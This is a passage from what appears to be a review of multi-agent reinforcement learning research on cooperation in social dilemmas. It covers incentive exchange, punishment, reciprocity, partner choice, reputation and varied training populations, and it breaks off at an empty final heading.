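If one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma always defects and the other always cooperates, the defector sends 4 and the cooperator, whose average is 0, replies with −4. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 4, which swaps the temptation and sucker's payoffs. Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns 3 and defecting earns 0. Against a defector, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 1.

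This calculation assumes that the cooperator has been exploited all along. With two players, a lone defector always ends up with its partner's average reward. If the pair has otherwise cooperated, that average is close to 3, so a single defection earns almost as much as cooperating. The exchange therefore deters persistent defection much more than occasional defection.

Altmann and colleagues compared the methods in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins with two and four players, and Harvest with twelve. They ran each method 20 times, first with constant rewards and then with rewards that changed in four ways: growing steadily to five times their original size, shrinking to about 2% of it, growing in steps, and oscillating so that all rewards were sometimes nearly equal.

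| Method | Constant rewards | Changing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| DRIVE | among the most cooperative in every game | hardly affected, apart from brief dips under oscillation |
| MATE | level with DRIVE in Coins and Harvest | held up only in Harvest under steady growth |
| LIO | less cooperative than both in two-player Coins | held up only in four-player Coins |
| Inequity aversion | less cooperative than DRIVE and MATE in two-player Coins | no better than selfish learners in Coins |

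The researchers rescaled each agent's returns to a standard range before learning, so changes in the size of the game's rewards do not affect selfish learners. Rescaling does not help MATE, because the tokens are added to the reward beforehand and their size relative to the game's reward still changes. LIO has a similar problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its largest possible incentive was 3 points, while defecting earned 1 point more than cooperating at the start and 5 points more after the rewards had grown steadily.

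MATE also failed when rewards shrank. Its threshold does not explain this, since a token that was large enough before would still be large enough. Perhaps the tokens then influenced the agents more than the game's own rewards did.

The comparison by Altmann and colleagues shows convincingly that fixed incentives are fragile when nobody adjusts them, but it gives less evidence of how well each method could do with careful tuning. They took the token size and inequity weights from earlier papers, and tuned the shared settings on two of the games with constant rewards. They copied the results for LOLA and POLA, two methods that shape an opponent's learning, from earlier publications.

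### Punishment and who pays for it

Perolat and colleagues' agents learned to tag rivals in Harvest because tagging left more apples for the tagger. In punishment in the stricter sense, the punisher gives something up and others benefit. Suppose an agent gives up 1 apple to fine an overharvester, and this saves half an apple for each of four agents, including the punisher. The four gain 1 apple overall, but the punisher loses half an apple. Each agent does best if another one punishes, so punishment is itself a public good. Social scientists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

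Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem by giving agents envy, which made it rewarding to fine an agent that was ahead. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave agents a motive to punish whatever their group punishes. Each time an agent has a co-player in range of its beam, all agents learn what that agent saw and whether it fired. Each agent uses these records to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. An agent then receives an intrinsic reward for firing when its classifier predicts punishment, a penalty twice as large for firing when it does not, and nothing for holding fire.

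They tested this in two games where agents must both share the work and agree on what work to do. In one, berries of a given colour grow faster the more common that colour is, and agents can replant berries in a different colour. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. The other is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where apples grow only if agents clean one kind more than the other. Agents take on the colour of their last planting or cleaning, and usually turn grey after eating, so others can recognise free riders. An agent that is hit once freezes for 25 steps, and it loses 10 points if it is hit again soon afterwards.

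In both games, groups with the classifier agreed on one kind of work more often and earned more than groups without it, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. Agents fired about as often as before in the berry game and more often in Cleanup, so the gain came from how they used the beam rather than from firing less.

The method strengthens whatever pattern of punishment appears first, whether or not it is a good one. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because chance behaviour early on favoured them. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that other games might lead their agents only to harmful or unfair norms.

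The experiment shows that agents can learn from one another whom to punish if they already have a motive to punish as the group does. It does not solve the second-order problem for selfish agents, because the researchers supplied that motive.

### When the assumptions fail

Each method depends on something that independent agents with different owners might not provide:

| Method | What agents must know | What co-players must do |
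|---|---|---|
| Gifting | only what they see | nothing |
| LIO | co-players' parameters and how they learn | accept the incentives and learn from them |
| MATE | a token size that suits the payoffs | answer honestly |
| DRIVE | neighbours' reported rewards | report and answer honestly |
| Learned sanctions | a public record of who punished whom | share the motive to punish |

LIO agents also solved both versions of the escape room, a simple game, without access to their co-players' parameters, though more slowly. Yang and colleagues had each agent estimate those parameters from its co-players' actions, but the agents still needed their co-players' observations and rewards.

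LIO's cooperative result does not hold when only one player can give incentives. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy gradient learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent defected and rewarded its partner for cooperating. The two agents' combined game reward was about −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. LIO also assumes that recipients cannot refuse an incentive, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from using incentives to exploit others.

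Agents that trained their classifiers only on punishments they had observed themselves earned more than ordinary learners but less than agents with the full public record. The method requires researchers to stop training the classifier partway through. When it kept learning, returns rose sharply and then fell, perhaps because the classifier forgot how to classify a behaviour that punishment had already eliminated.

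Honesty is the hardest assumption to drop in DRIVE. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector that never reports its reward avoids the penalty and keeps the full temptation payoff of 4 points, more than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. Altmann and colleagues' own payoff table shows this, although they argue that silence brings no stable advantage. In larger groups, one honest neighbour is enough to penalize a defector, but only if the defector reports its reward. A responder could also gain by exaggerating, because a lower reply increases its own adjusted reward.

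DRIVE also assumes that rewards change equally for everyone. Suppose one agent earns three times as much as its partner from every outcome, so that mutual cooperation gives them 9 and 3. If both report, the richer agent ends up with 9 − 6 − 6 = −3. Mutual defection gives them 3 and 1, which leaves the richer agent with 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so it would do better if both defected.

*AI Mother Tongue* (2025) reports that in Phan and colleagues' experiments with MATE, cooperation continued despite communication failures and agents that broke the protocol. Altmann and colleagues write that fixed-token methods break down if the exchange is unavailable. Both can be true, since a method may tolerate some lost messages and still fail when no agents take part.

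## Experiments with reciprocity, partner choice and reputation

Agents that pay one another need a way to make the payments and, in several methods, honest reports about rewards. Agents can also influence one another without payments, by treating a co-player based on its past behavior. An agent can reciprocate by cooperating only with partners that cooperate with it, choose its partners and exclude defectors, or respond to a co-player's reputation, which reflects how that co-player treated others.

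Reciprocity, partner choice and reputation all work by making a defector lose something later. Agents therefore have to recognise one another, observe accurately what others did, and meet again. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma each agent gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If a partner answers each defection with one round of mutual defection, a defector gains 1 point and then loses 2. But if the partner notices only 60% of defections and the chance of another meeting is 80%, the expected loss is 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 points, which is less than the 1 point gained, so defecting is still the better choice.

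### Switching between two trained policies

Tit for tat copies its partner's last move. In a sequential social dilemma no single move counts as cooperating, so an agent needs another way to tell whether its partner has defected. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, proposed a rule called approximate Markov tit for tat (amTFT). Before the game, they train two policies in self-play: a cooperative one, for which both agents receive the sum of their rewards, and a defecting one, for which each receives only its own. During the game, the agent does the following:

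1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. When its partner's action differs from what the cooperative policy would have done, the agent estimates how much the partner gained. It simulates the rest of the game many times, half the time from the partner's actual action and half from the cooperative one, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average reward is the gain.
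3. It adds up these gains and keeps cooperating while the total stays below a threshold.
4. When the total passes the threshold, the agent works out how many turns of defection would cost the partner more than α times the total. It defects for that many turns, resets the total to zero and cooperates again.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the partner gains 1 point from one defection and loses 2 from each turn of mutual defection. With α = 1.5, one turn of punishment is enough, and with α = 3 the agent needs two. A higher threshold makes the agent more tolerant of errors in its own estimates, but it also lets the partner gain more from defecting before the agent punishes it.

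Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the rule in Coins and in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so two cooperators hit the ball gently back and forth. They compared it with a rule that switches to defection forever the first time the partner's action differs from the cooperative policy's. The table gives points per game, first for Coins and then for Pong.

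| Rule | Score against a copy of itself | Score against a defector, compared with two defectors | What a partner gains by always cooperating instead of always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 / −1 | −58 / −18 | −41 / −14 |
| Always defect | 2 / −7 | 0 / 0 | −58 / −19 |
| amTFT | 63 / −2 | −16 / −1 | 33 / 2.5 |
| Defect forever after any deviation | 2 / −7 | 0 / 0 | −59 / −18 |

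Only amTFT made cooperating the better choice for its partner. The unforgiving rule behaved almost exactly like a defector because two cooperative policies from separate training runs don't always choose the same moves. An agent that takes a different path to its own coin harms nobody, but the unforgiving rule counts the detour as a defection. amTFT estimates the gain from the detour as about zero, so it keeps cooperating.

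In another experiment, Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed one player's rule in Coins and trained a selfish learner against it. The learner came to exploit a player that always cooperated, but it learned to cooperate with an amTFT player. The amTFT player also earned more than a selfish one would have, so a self-interested owner has a reason to choose amTFT, even in a game where a purely prosocial agent would lose out. The researchers tried to repeat this in Pong, but training was unstable.

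To use the rule, a designer needs an agent that can see its partner's actions, knows how they affect the partner's reward and can simulate the game. The game must also have a single clear way to cooperate. Cleanup does not, because the group does best if some agents clean while others eat, and the sum of rewards does not determine which agents should do each job.

### Judging a partner by results

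If an agent can't see its partner's actions, it may still notice that it is doing badly. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, used the same two policies with a simpler switching rule. The agent cooperates as long as its average reward so far is above

(1 − α) × r(CC) + α × r(CD)

and defects otherwise. Here r(CC) is its average reward when both players cooperate, and r(CD) is its average when it cooperates with a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.85. A partner that defects in fewer than one round in twenty stays above it. For games of limited length, Peysakhovich and Lerer replaced r(CC) with a low percentile of the rewards in simulated games between cooperators, so that ordinary bad luck would rarely set off a punishment. A partner can end a punishment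 sooner by giving the agent extra reward, which they call giving flowers to apologise.

"Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information" tests a rule under which an agent cooperates as long as its own rewards stay above a threshold. In the game Fishery, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1 point to the agent that catches it. If that agent leaves it alone, the fish swims across, matures and is worth 3 points to the other agent. Agents using the rule cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from exploiting them fully. In Pong, the rule did as well as approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) with far less computation.

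Peysakhovich and Lerer then made an agent's rewards a less reliable sign of what its partner had done. In "risky" Pong, when a player scores, the opponent loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so the average loss is still 2. After a defector scores ten times, there is a 35% chance that its opponent has lost nothing.

| Rule and game | Score against a copy of itself | Score against a defector, compared with two defectors | Partner's gain from cooperating |
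|---|---|---|---|
| Results only, ordinary Pong | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Results only, risky Pong | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT, ordinary Pong | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| amTFT, risky Pong | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In games of 1,000 steps, partners now did better by defecting against the results-only agents. The guarantee that partners can't gain by defecting holds only in the long run, and these games were too short. The amTFT agents still deterred defection because they judge an action by its expected effect. They did worse with copies of themselves, though, probably because random penalties also make the simulated gains noisier and cause false alarms.

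People seem to make the same mistake as the results-only agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite an experiment by Cushman and colleagues in which one person chose between a die that usually split some money evenly and one that usually didn't. Others based their judgments of that person heavily on how the die landed, not only on which die the person had picked.

### Matching a co-player's niceness

In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) aimed for reciprocity that comes in degrees, works in larger groups and needs no simulator. They trained "innovators", which learn from the game's reward alone, alongside "imitators", which also receive an intrinsic reward of −(N₁ − N₂)², where N₁ is the imitator's own niceness and N₂ is the innovator's. Niceness is a running total in which older actions count for less.

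The researchers measured niceness in two ways. The first was a handwritten score. An agent loses a point for taking the other player's coin in Coins, gains a point for removing waste in Cleanup, and in Harvest scores each apple it eats by how many others grow nearby, up to three. The second was a neural network that learns how much each of the innovator's actions raises or lowers the imitator's future reward. The imitator then applies the same network to its own actions, which works only in games where both players have the same options and payoffs.

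This penalty produces both retaliation and forgiveness. If niceness fades by 10% a step in Coins, an innovator that took the wrong coin one step ago has a niceness of −0.9. An imitator that does nothing has a penalty of 0.9² = 0.81, while one that takes a wrong coin now has a niceness of −1 and a penalty of only 0.01. Ten steps after the innovator's defection, its niceness has recovered to −0.35. The penalty is then 0.12 for doing nothing and 0.42 for retaliating, so the imitator is better off not retaliating.

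In Coins, pairs with an imitator earned more than selfish pairs, but they didn't get near the almost perfect cooperation that Lerer and Peysakhovich had reported. Eccles and colleagues think Lerer and Peysakhovich's method did better because switching between two sharply different policies gives a learning partner a clearer signal. In Cleanup and Harvest, they put one innovator with four imitators. In Cleanup, the innovator periodically went to clean the river and several imitators followed. In Harvest, the group first depleted the apples, as selfish groups do, and later recovered. The hand-written measure worked faster and better than the learned one.

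A single innovator with four followers is about the easiest case for reciprocity. In the public goods example with four players, a coin put into the fund normally returns half a coin to its giver. If the three others match every coin, the giver gets back two. If there are instead two innovators and two imitators that match the innovators' average, a coin from one innovator brings in only one more from the two imitators combined, and the giver breaks even. Eccles and colleagues did not train groups with several innovators and several imitators, so it is uncertain how much of the effect would remain in such groups.

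They tested how strongly the imitators responded by training a model to predict every agent's actions in Cleanup and using it to estimate how much each agent affected the others. With the hand-written measure, the innovator's influence on imitators was 0.97, compared with 0.30 or less between other pairs. With the learned measure it was 0.35, not far above the 0.27 between ordinary selfish agents.

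Cooperation ended when the innovator no longer met imitators. Eccles and colleagues put together several copies of an innovator that had learned to clean and let them continue learning. Cleaning and total reward fell quickly. The innovator had learned to clean because cleaning increased its reward when imitators were present, and it unlearned the behavior when they were absent.

### Choosing partners

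When reciprocity is limited to two players, neither can switch partners. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) lets selfish agents choose whom to play. In each round, every agent sees only the others' last moves and picks a partner, who can't refuse. The two then play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each seeing the other's last move. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner 0. Each agent has one small network for choosing partners and another for playing, and its only reward is the game's payoffs.

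Partner choice gives agents a reason to cooperate. Defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point more than cooperating, but a cooperative agent earns 3 points from an additional game each time another cooperator picks it in the next round, and several agents may pick it at once.

When Anastassacos and colleagues paired agents at random, all of them learned to defect and never recovered. With partner choice, averaged over 14 runs, cooperation developed in four phases:

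| Phase | Begins at about episode | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | To defect. They can't yet choose partners well, so a good record brings no benefit. |
| 2 | 2,500 | To pick partners that cooperated last time, and to defect on them. |
| 3 | 5,000 | To defect when the other player's last move was a defection. Exploitation falls steeply, and mutual cooperation climbs from about episode 7,500. |
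| 4 | 15,000 | To keep cooperating. Most agents now copy the other player's last move, and most games end in mutual cooperation. |

By episode 10,000, 90% of the partners that agents chose had cooperated in their previous game. In the second phase, agents chose cooperators only to exploit them. This meant that cooperators played more games than anyone else, so agents that occasionally cooperated while exploring could learn that cooperating was rewarding.

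The payoffs probably mattered in that phase. The sucker's payoff is 0, so a cooperator never loses points by playing an extra game, even against a defector. If it were −1, the most popular agents would have lost a point each time another agent exploited them, and cooperation might have died out before any agent learned to retaliate.

Exploration had to fall within a fairly narrow range. With more exploration, the population moved through the phases sooner but ended up cooperating less. With too little, it did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

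### Excluding defectors and rewiring networks

Partner choice only partly excluded defectors. Few agents picked them, and plots of who played with whom showed them at the edges and cooperators in the middle. But a defector could still pick a cooperator in every round, and the cooperator had to play, so retaliation was also necessary to deter defection. Exclusion alone might be enough if agents could refuse a game, but Anastassacos and colleagues did not test this.

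Retaliating also reduced an agent's rewards, because other agents saw only a player's last move, not the reason for it. An agent that defected on a defector looked like a defector in the next round, and fewer agents picked it. The agents that always cooperated therefore earned the most in the third phase. They avoided the losses from retaliating, while other agents' retaliation limited defection. This is the second-order free-rider problem again. If enough agents stopped retaliating, defection would once more bring higher rewards than cooperation.

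Researchers disagree about whether partner choice makes that problem better or worse. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) argues that it helps. In networks where agents can change their connections, cooperators cluster together and gain many more partners than others, so agents compete to look cooperative, and punishing a defector becomes a way to earn a good name. In the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, the opposite happened. The results differ because punishment earns a good name only if others can tell it apart from ordinary defection, and a record of one move is too short for that.

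The agents in that experiment could in effect redraw their whole network every round. In 2008, Fu and colleagues studied slower rewiring in an evolutionary model where players drop partners with low reputations. This rewiring also favoured cooperation, but the players did not learn by reinforcement. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* cites later work that confirms the benefit of partner choice for Q-learners in a changing environment.

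### Reputations under a fixed rule

Reputation lets an agent respond to a co-player it has never met, but it requires a rule for what counts as good behaviour. Under the simplest rule, image scoring, cooperating raises an agent's score and defecting lowers it. Under a stricter rule, stern judging, an agent earns a good reputation by cooperating with agents in good standing or defecting on those in bad standing, and a bad reputation otherwise. Stern judging would have protected the punishers in the partner-choice experiment, but it requires observers to know the standing of an agent's co-player as well as the agent's move.

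Even an ideal reputation rule does not guarantee cooperation. If everyone defects regardless of a co-player's reputation, a good reputation brings no help. An agent that helps others to earn one only loses reward, and the rule does not lead learners out of this state. Stern judging also allows an equilibrium in which agents help those in bad standing and defect on those in good standing. Helping a bad agent earns the helper a bad reputation, so everyone ends up bad and receives help. An agent that stops helping becomes good and is then refused help. The group cooperates fully, but an outsider that follows the usual convention of helping good agents and defecting on bad ones would defect on all of its members.

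In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Anastassacos, García and others used two methods to get learners past universal defection. They placed agents with fixed rules in the population, so that a good reputation had some value from the start. They also added an intrinsic reward, replacing an agent's own reward r with αr + (1 − α)S, where S is what the agent would earn against a copy of itself. If helping lowers an agent's reward by 0.3 and raises the other player's by 0.5, two helpers earn 0.2 each. Helping an agent that gives nothing back then has a value of −0.3α + 0.2(1 − α), which is positive when α is below 0.4. The intrinsic reward works for the same reason as reward sharing, and a designer has to supply it.

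### Learning how to judge

With a fixed rule, agents are ready only for populations that use that rule. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method called COOPER in which agents learn how to judge others as well as how to act on the judgements. Ten agents sit in a fixed network and play with random partners. Each keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, starting at 0, and updates it as follows:

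1. It combines its scores with those of its neighbours in the network, which amounts to gossip.
2. It decides what to do, using these combined scores.
3. After the game, it revises its score for the co-player in light of their last two games together.

Neural networks perform all three steps and learn together. They learn almost entirely from the game's rewards, which the researchers present as the only source of learning. However, the researchers also penalise each agent for scores that differ from its neighbours' average. The penalty does not specify which behaviour is good, but it pushes agents towards agreement, which is part of what a norm requires.

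Their main rival is LR2, a 2025 method by Ren and colleagues that builds reputation into the reward. As Song and colleagues describe it, LR2 multiplies an agent's reward by 0.5 + 0.5ξ, where ξ is its average score among its neighbours. They argue that this discourages cooperation, because a cooperator exploited by a defector loses c if its reputation is perfect but only half of c if its reputation is neutral. The argument is correct but incomplete, since a perfect reputation also doubles the benefits an agent receives compared with a neutral one. Whether the losses or the benefits dominate depends on how often others help the agent.

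Groups of ten COOPER agents learned to cooperate, whereas ordinary PPO learners defected. Cooperation was highest in networks with a few highly connected hubs, lower in networks with mostly local links and lowest when every agent was connected to every other. COOPER also beat LR2, but Song and colleagues made the game easier for this comparison because LR2 struggled with harder versions. They used a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, which gives agents far more reason to protect their reputations than the cost of 0.3 used elsewhere. In a grid version of Coins, the improvement was only moderate.

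Two further tests each removed one source of information. Without gossip, cooperation fell noticeably because each agent knew only about its own games. Without the revision after each game, cooperation did not emerge at all, because gossip had no accurate information to pass on.

Song and colleagues also placed one COOPER agent among nine agents with fixed rules. In one test, the nine cooperated only with agents whose reputation was above 0.5. Each act of cooperation raised a score by 0.25, so a newcomer judged only on one agent's direct experience would need to cooperate with that agent three times. The COOPER agent learned to cooperate long enough to pass the threshold, and the nine then began to cooperate with it and with one another. In a mixed group, it cooperated reliably with agents that would punish it and a little less with two that always cooperated. It had learned to exploit those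 two, but not so openly that it would damage its reputation. A reputation system protects unconditional cooperators only to the extent that other agents penalize those who exploit them.

The norms that emerged between COOPER agents differed from most well-known rules, which lead agents to cooperate with a partner that cooperated last time. In the fully connected network, COOPER agents tended to defect after mutual cooperation and cooperate after mutual defection. A pair that followed this strictly would cooperate half the time, which may partly explain why this network had the least cooperation. In networks with hubs, the less connected agents cooperated after every outcome except mutual cooperation, when they cooperated only some of the time. Song and colleagues see this as flexibility, but it is also a convention specific to one population, which agents from another would find hard to interpret.

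### People in Cleanup, with and without identities

In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much recognition matters to people by having 120 participants play Cleanup in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes of about two minutes in which every player had a different colour and bars showed how much each had cleaned recently. In seven other episodes, the other players all looked alike and participants saw only their own bar. Half the groups started with the first version and half with the second, and players earned half a penny per point.

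Groups cleaned much more, and earned more, when players could tell one another apart. They also took turns at the river more often, but did not divide it into territories. The groups that took turns most tended to earn the most.

The experiment is strong evidence that anonymity harms cooperation in this game. However, the anonymous version removed both the players' distinct colours and the record of who had cleaned, so the result does not separate the effect of recognising players from the effect of observing their behaviour accurately. Players could also fine one another, giving up 4 points to take away 40. Distinct colours make it easier to fine the right person, so targeted punishment may also explain part of the difference.

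Hughes and colleagues then trained reinforcement learning agents to reproduce the result. Each agent had an intrinsic reward of

−α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

where c is how much the agent has cleaned recently and c̄ is the group's average. They set α at about 2.7 and β at about 0.18, so falling behind the group hurts far more than doing extra. If the average is 5, an agent with 2 loses 8.1 points and an agent with 8 loses 0.54. For the anonymous version, they added heavy noise to what agents knew about one another's cleaning.

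The agents, like the people, cleaned more and earned more when they had accurate information. This similarity was nearly guaranteed, since an agent can't keep up with an average it can't see. The turn-taking is better evidence for the model, because the reward doesn't include it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that taking turns is easier to discover than dividing up the river. When an agent in the orchard sees a cleaner return, it soon finds fewer apples growing, whereas five agents exploring at random will almost never keep to five separate stretches of river.

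They also argue that earlier methods, including the imitators of Eccles and colleagues, would predict no effect of anonymity. That seems right for inequity aversion, which depends only on how rewards are distributed. It is less convincing for the imitators, because their reward compares them with one particular innovator and the method would not work if they could not tell which agent that was.

### The last meeting

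Cooperation suffered in the experiments where players failed to recognize one another and in those where they failed to observe one another's behavior. None of the experiments varied how often the players met while holding everything else fixed. A known final meeting would remove the deterrent to defection, as it does in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, whether that deterrent is retaliation, avoidance or a bad reputation.

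Most of these experiments did not let players know when a game would end. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their Coins agents in games that could end at any step, and Hughes and colleagues did not tell people how long an episode would last. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested their agents in games of fixed length, but the defecting policies they tested against had never trained with a known ending, so they could not have learned to wait until the end to defect. Results like these probably overstate how well reciprocity would work against a partner that knows how many steps remain.

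## Experiments that vary the training population

Agents that learn together adapt to one another's habits, so their policies can fail with a partner whose habits are different. A group that has learned to cooperate through punishment or reputation may have the same weakness. Researchers have therefore changed whom agents train with, either by giving them more varied partners or by choosing which agents to copy during training.

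### Swapping partners between training runs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much agents depend on their training partners. They trained a pair of independent learners several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired the first player from each run with the second players from the others. The proportional loss is (D − O) / D, where D is the average total reward of partners from the same run and O is the average for partners from different runs.

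In one game, Laser Tag, an agent earns a point each time it hits its rival twice. On the smallest map, swapping partners cut the pair's total by 34%, from 30.4 to 20.0. On the largest, where agents saw less of the map, the total fell by 72%, from 20.2 to 5.7. In a version of Gathering without the beam, it fell by only 0.3%, presumably because agents could collect apples without coordinating.

Laser Tag is not a social dilemma, so these agents lost coordination, not cooperation. But cooperating in Wolfpack or Cleanup also takes coordination. The unforgiving rule that Lerer and Peysakhovich tried in Coins also failed because of differences between separate training runs.

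### Policy-space response oracles

An agent that trains with many partners can't rely on the habits of one. Policy-space response oracles, the algorithm that Lanctot and colleagues proposed, builds up a set of partners as follows:

1. Give each player one policy, which moves at random.
2. Play the policies against one another and enter the average returns in an empirical payoff matrix.
3. From the matrix, compute a mixture for each player, which is a probability for each of its policies.
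4. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the other players' mixtures. The opponents no longer learn, so this is an ordinary single-agent problem, and the result is approximately a best reply.
5. Add the new policies, fill in the missing payoffs and return to step 3.

If the rule in step 3 puts all the weight on the policies still in training, the algorithm reduces to independent learning. If it weights all earlier policies equally, the result is an older method called fictitious play. Lanctot and colleagues argue against always mixing according to a Nash equilibrium of the table, because new policies would then adapt to that equilibrium and be unprepared for anything outside it. They instead give every policy a minimum probability.

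The table grows quickly, reaching 100,000 cells with ten policies for each of five players. For the swap test, Lanctot and colleagues used a version that uses fewer computing resources. It trains a fixed number of policies in parallel and estimates the mixtures from sampled games without storing a table. The figures are total rewards in Laser Tag, first with partners from the same run and then with partners from different runs.

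| Map | Independent learners | Parallel version, ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30.4 / 20.0 | 28.2 / 26.6 |
| Middle | 23.1 / 9.1 | 27.0 / 23.5 |
| Largest | 20.2 / 5.7 | 18.7 / 15.9 |

The loss fell to between 6% and 15%. For the middle map, the reported loss is 8.2%, but the loss calculated from the reported returns is 13%. On the largest map, five levels did almost as well as ten.

In a social dilemma, however, adding best replies may not produce partners that reward cooperation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, if the algorithm starts with a policy that cooperates half the time whatever its partner does, the best reply is to always defect. Always defecting is also the best reply to any mixture of these two policies. If the algorithm finds exact best replies, it therefore never adds a policy that rewards cooperation, although two such policies could each earn 3 points a round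 when paired.

### Copying the most successful agents

Population-based training also uses many agents, but they all keep learning at once, and the program regularly replaces weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents this way to play Capture the Flag in a 3D video game. For each match, the program drew teammates and opponents of similar skill from the population. Each agent learned from an internal reward with its own weights on events such as capturing a flag. When the program copied an agent that won often, it slightly changed these weights, along with settings such as the learning rate.

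On maps the agents had never seen, they won more often than strong human players, both with and against unfamiliar people. Two professional game testers practised against one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only a quarter of their games.

Selecting winners works here because teammates win together, but in a social dilemma it selects free riders. In the four-player coin game, a player who gives nothing always ends ten coins ahead of a giver in the same group, so a program that copies the richest players copies free riders. Copying the richest groups instead selects givers, because a group of givers ends with twice as many coins as a group of keepers.

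Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested both kinds of selection in Cleanup and Harvest. They trained 50 agents and drew five for each episode. Some agents had a tiny "reward network", which took in every player's recent rewards and produced an intrinsic reward. The agents learned by actor-critic methods while evolution adjusted the network's weights. Policies were always subject to selection on their own returns, but the researchers varied how they assigned and selected the reward networks:

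| Reward network | Grouping of players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | random | total reward of 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest |
| None | cooperators with cooperators | no better |
| One per agent, selected on that agent's return | random | no better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent, selected on that agent's return | cooperators with cooperators | high in both games |
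| One shared by all five players, selected on the group's return | random | high in both games |

When each agent has its own network, selection tends to remove networks that make their agents clean or hold back, because doing so lowers an agent's return relative to the others. Grouping cooperators together avoids this, but it requires a reliable measure of how cooperative each agent is. When all players in an episode share a network, none can gain from having a more selfish network than the rest, and selection favors the networks whose groups get the highest returns. Groups with a shared network did about as well as Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents, whose inequity-aversion weights the researchers had to find by search.

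The evolved networks also differed between games. In Cleanup, a simple preference for others being rewarded seemed to be enough, while the Harvest networks combined two opposing terms, perhaps because agents also had to react to overharvesting.

This partly answers whether concern for others could evolve among learning agents, a question Hughes and colleagues left open. It can if selection acts on groups, but the experiment imposes group selection by giving every player in an episode the same network, which no player can exchange for a selfish one. Agents with different owners would be closer to the condition with separate networks and random grouping, where evolution barely helped. The agents also knew one another's rewards exactly, as inequity-averse agents must.

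### Larger and more varied populations

Training more agents at once is the simplest way to vary their partners. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) trained populations of one to eight agents in HarvestPatch and three games without a social dilemma. They measured diversity as the estimated probability that two agents from a population would choose different actions in the same situation. Larger populations were more diverse in all four games, and so were HarvestPatch populations whose agents had different social value orientations. But larger populations earned higher rewards only in a cooking game and Capture the Flag, and most of the improvement came from going from one agent to two. Population size made no significant difference to rewards in HarvestPatch, the one social dilemma.

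Eight selfish agents may all overharvest in slightly different ways. Two agents that take different routes to the last apple count as diverse by this measure, but a partner learns nothing about restraint from either.

McKee and colleagues also varied the number of maps. Agents trained on about 1,000 maps did nearly as well on new maps as on their training maps. In HarvestPatch, though, the highest returns went to an agent trained on a single map that joined five agents trained on 10,000. The reverse pairing gave the lowest returns. Perhaps agents with more varied training left more apples for the newcomer to take. If so, the newcomer's high return came from exploiting the group, and an agent's own return is a poor test of whether it cooperates well with strangers.

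Ranked policy memory, an early method designed for unfamiliar partners, draws on agents' past policies. In *RPM*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) saved policies throughout training and sorted them into ranks by the return they had earned. In some episodes, the program replaced every agent's policy by picking a rank at random and then a policy within it. Ranking matters because many poor policies are saved early in training. If a memory holds 600 policies in the lowest of 20 ranks and 60 in total across the other 19, a uniform draw from the whole memory picks a lowest-rank policy 91% of the time, compared with 5% for a draw by rank.

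With this memory, agents trained by a multi-agent version of PPO earned about 402% more on average in six tests with unfamiliar partners. But the result depended on how wide the ranks were. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the average return was 10.6 with the narrowest ranks, 4.2 with the widest, and 9.8 with random draws and no ranks. These scores come from the test scenarios, so the chosen width may suit those particular partners.

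### Covering the behaviour that agents will meet

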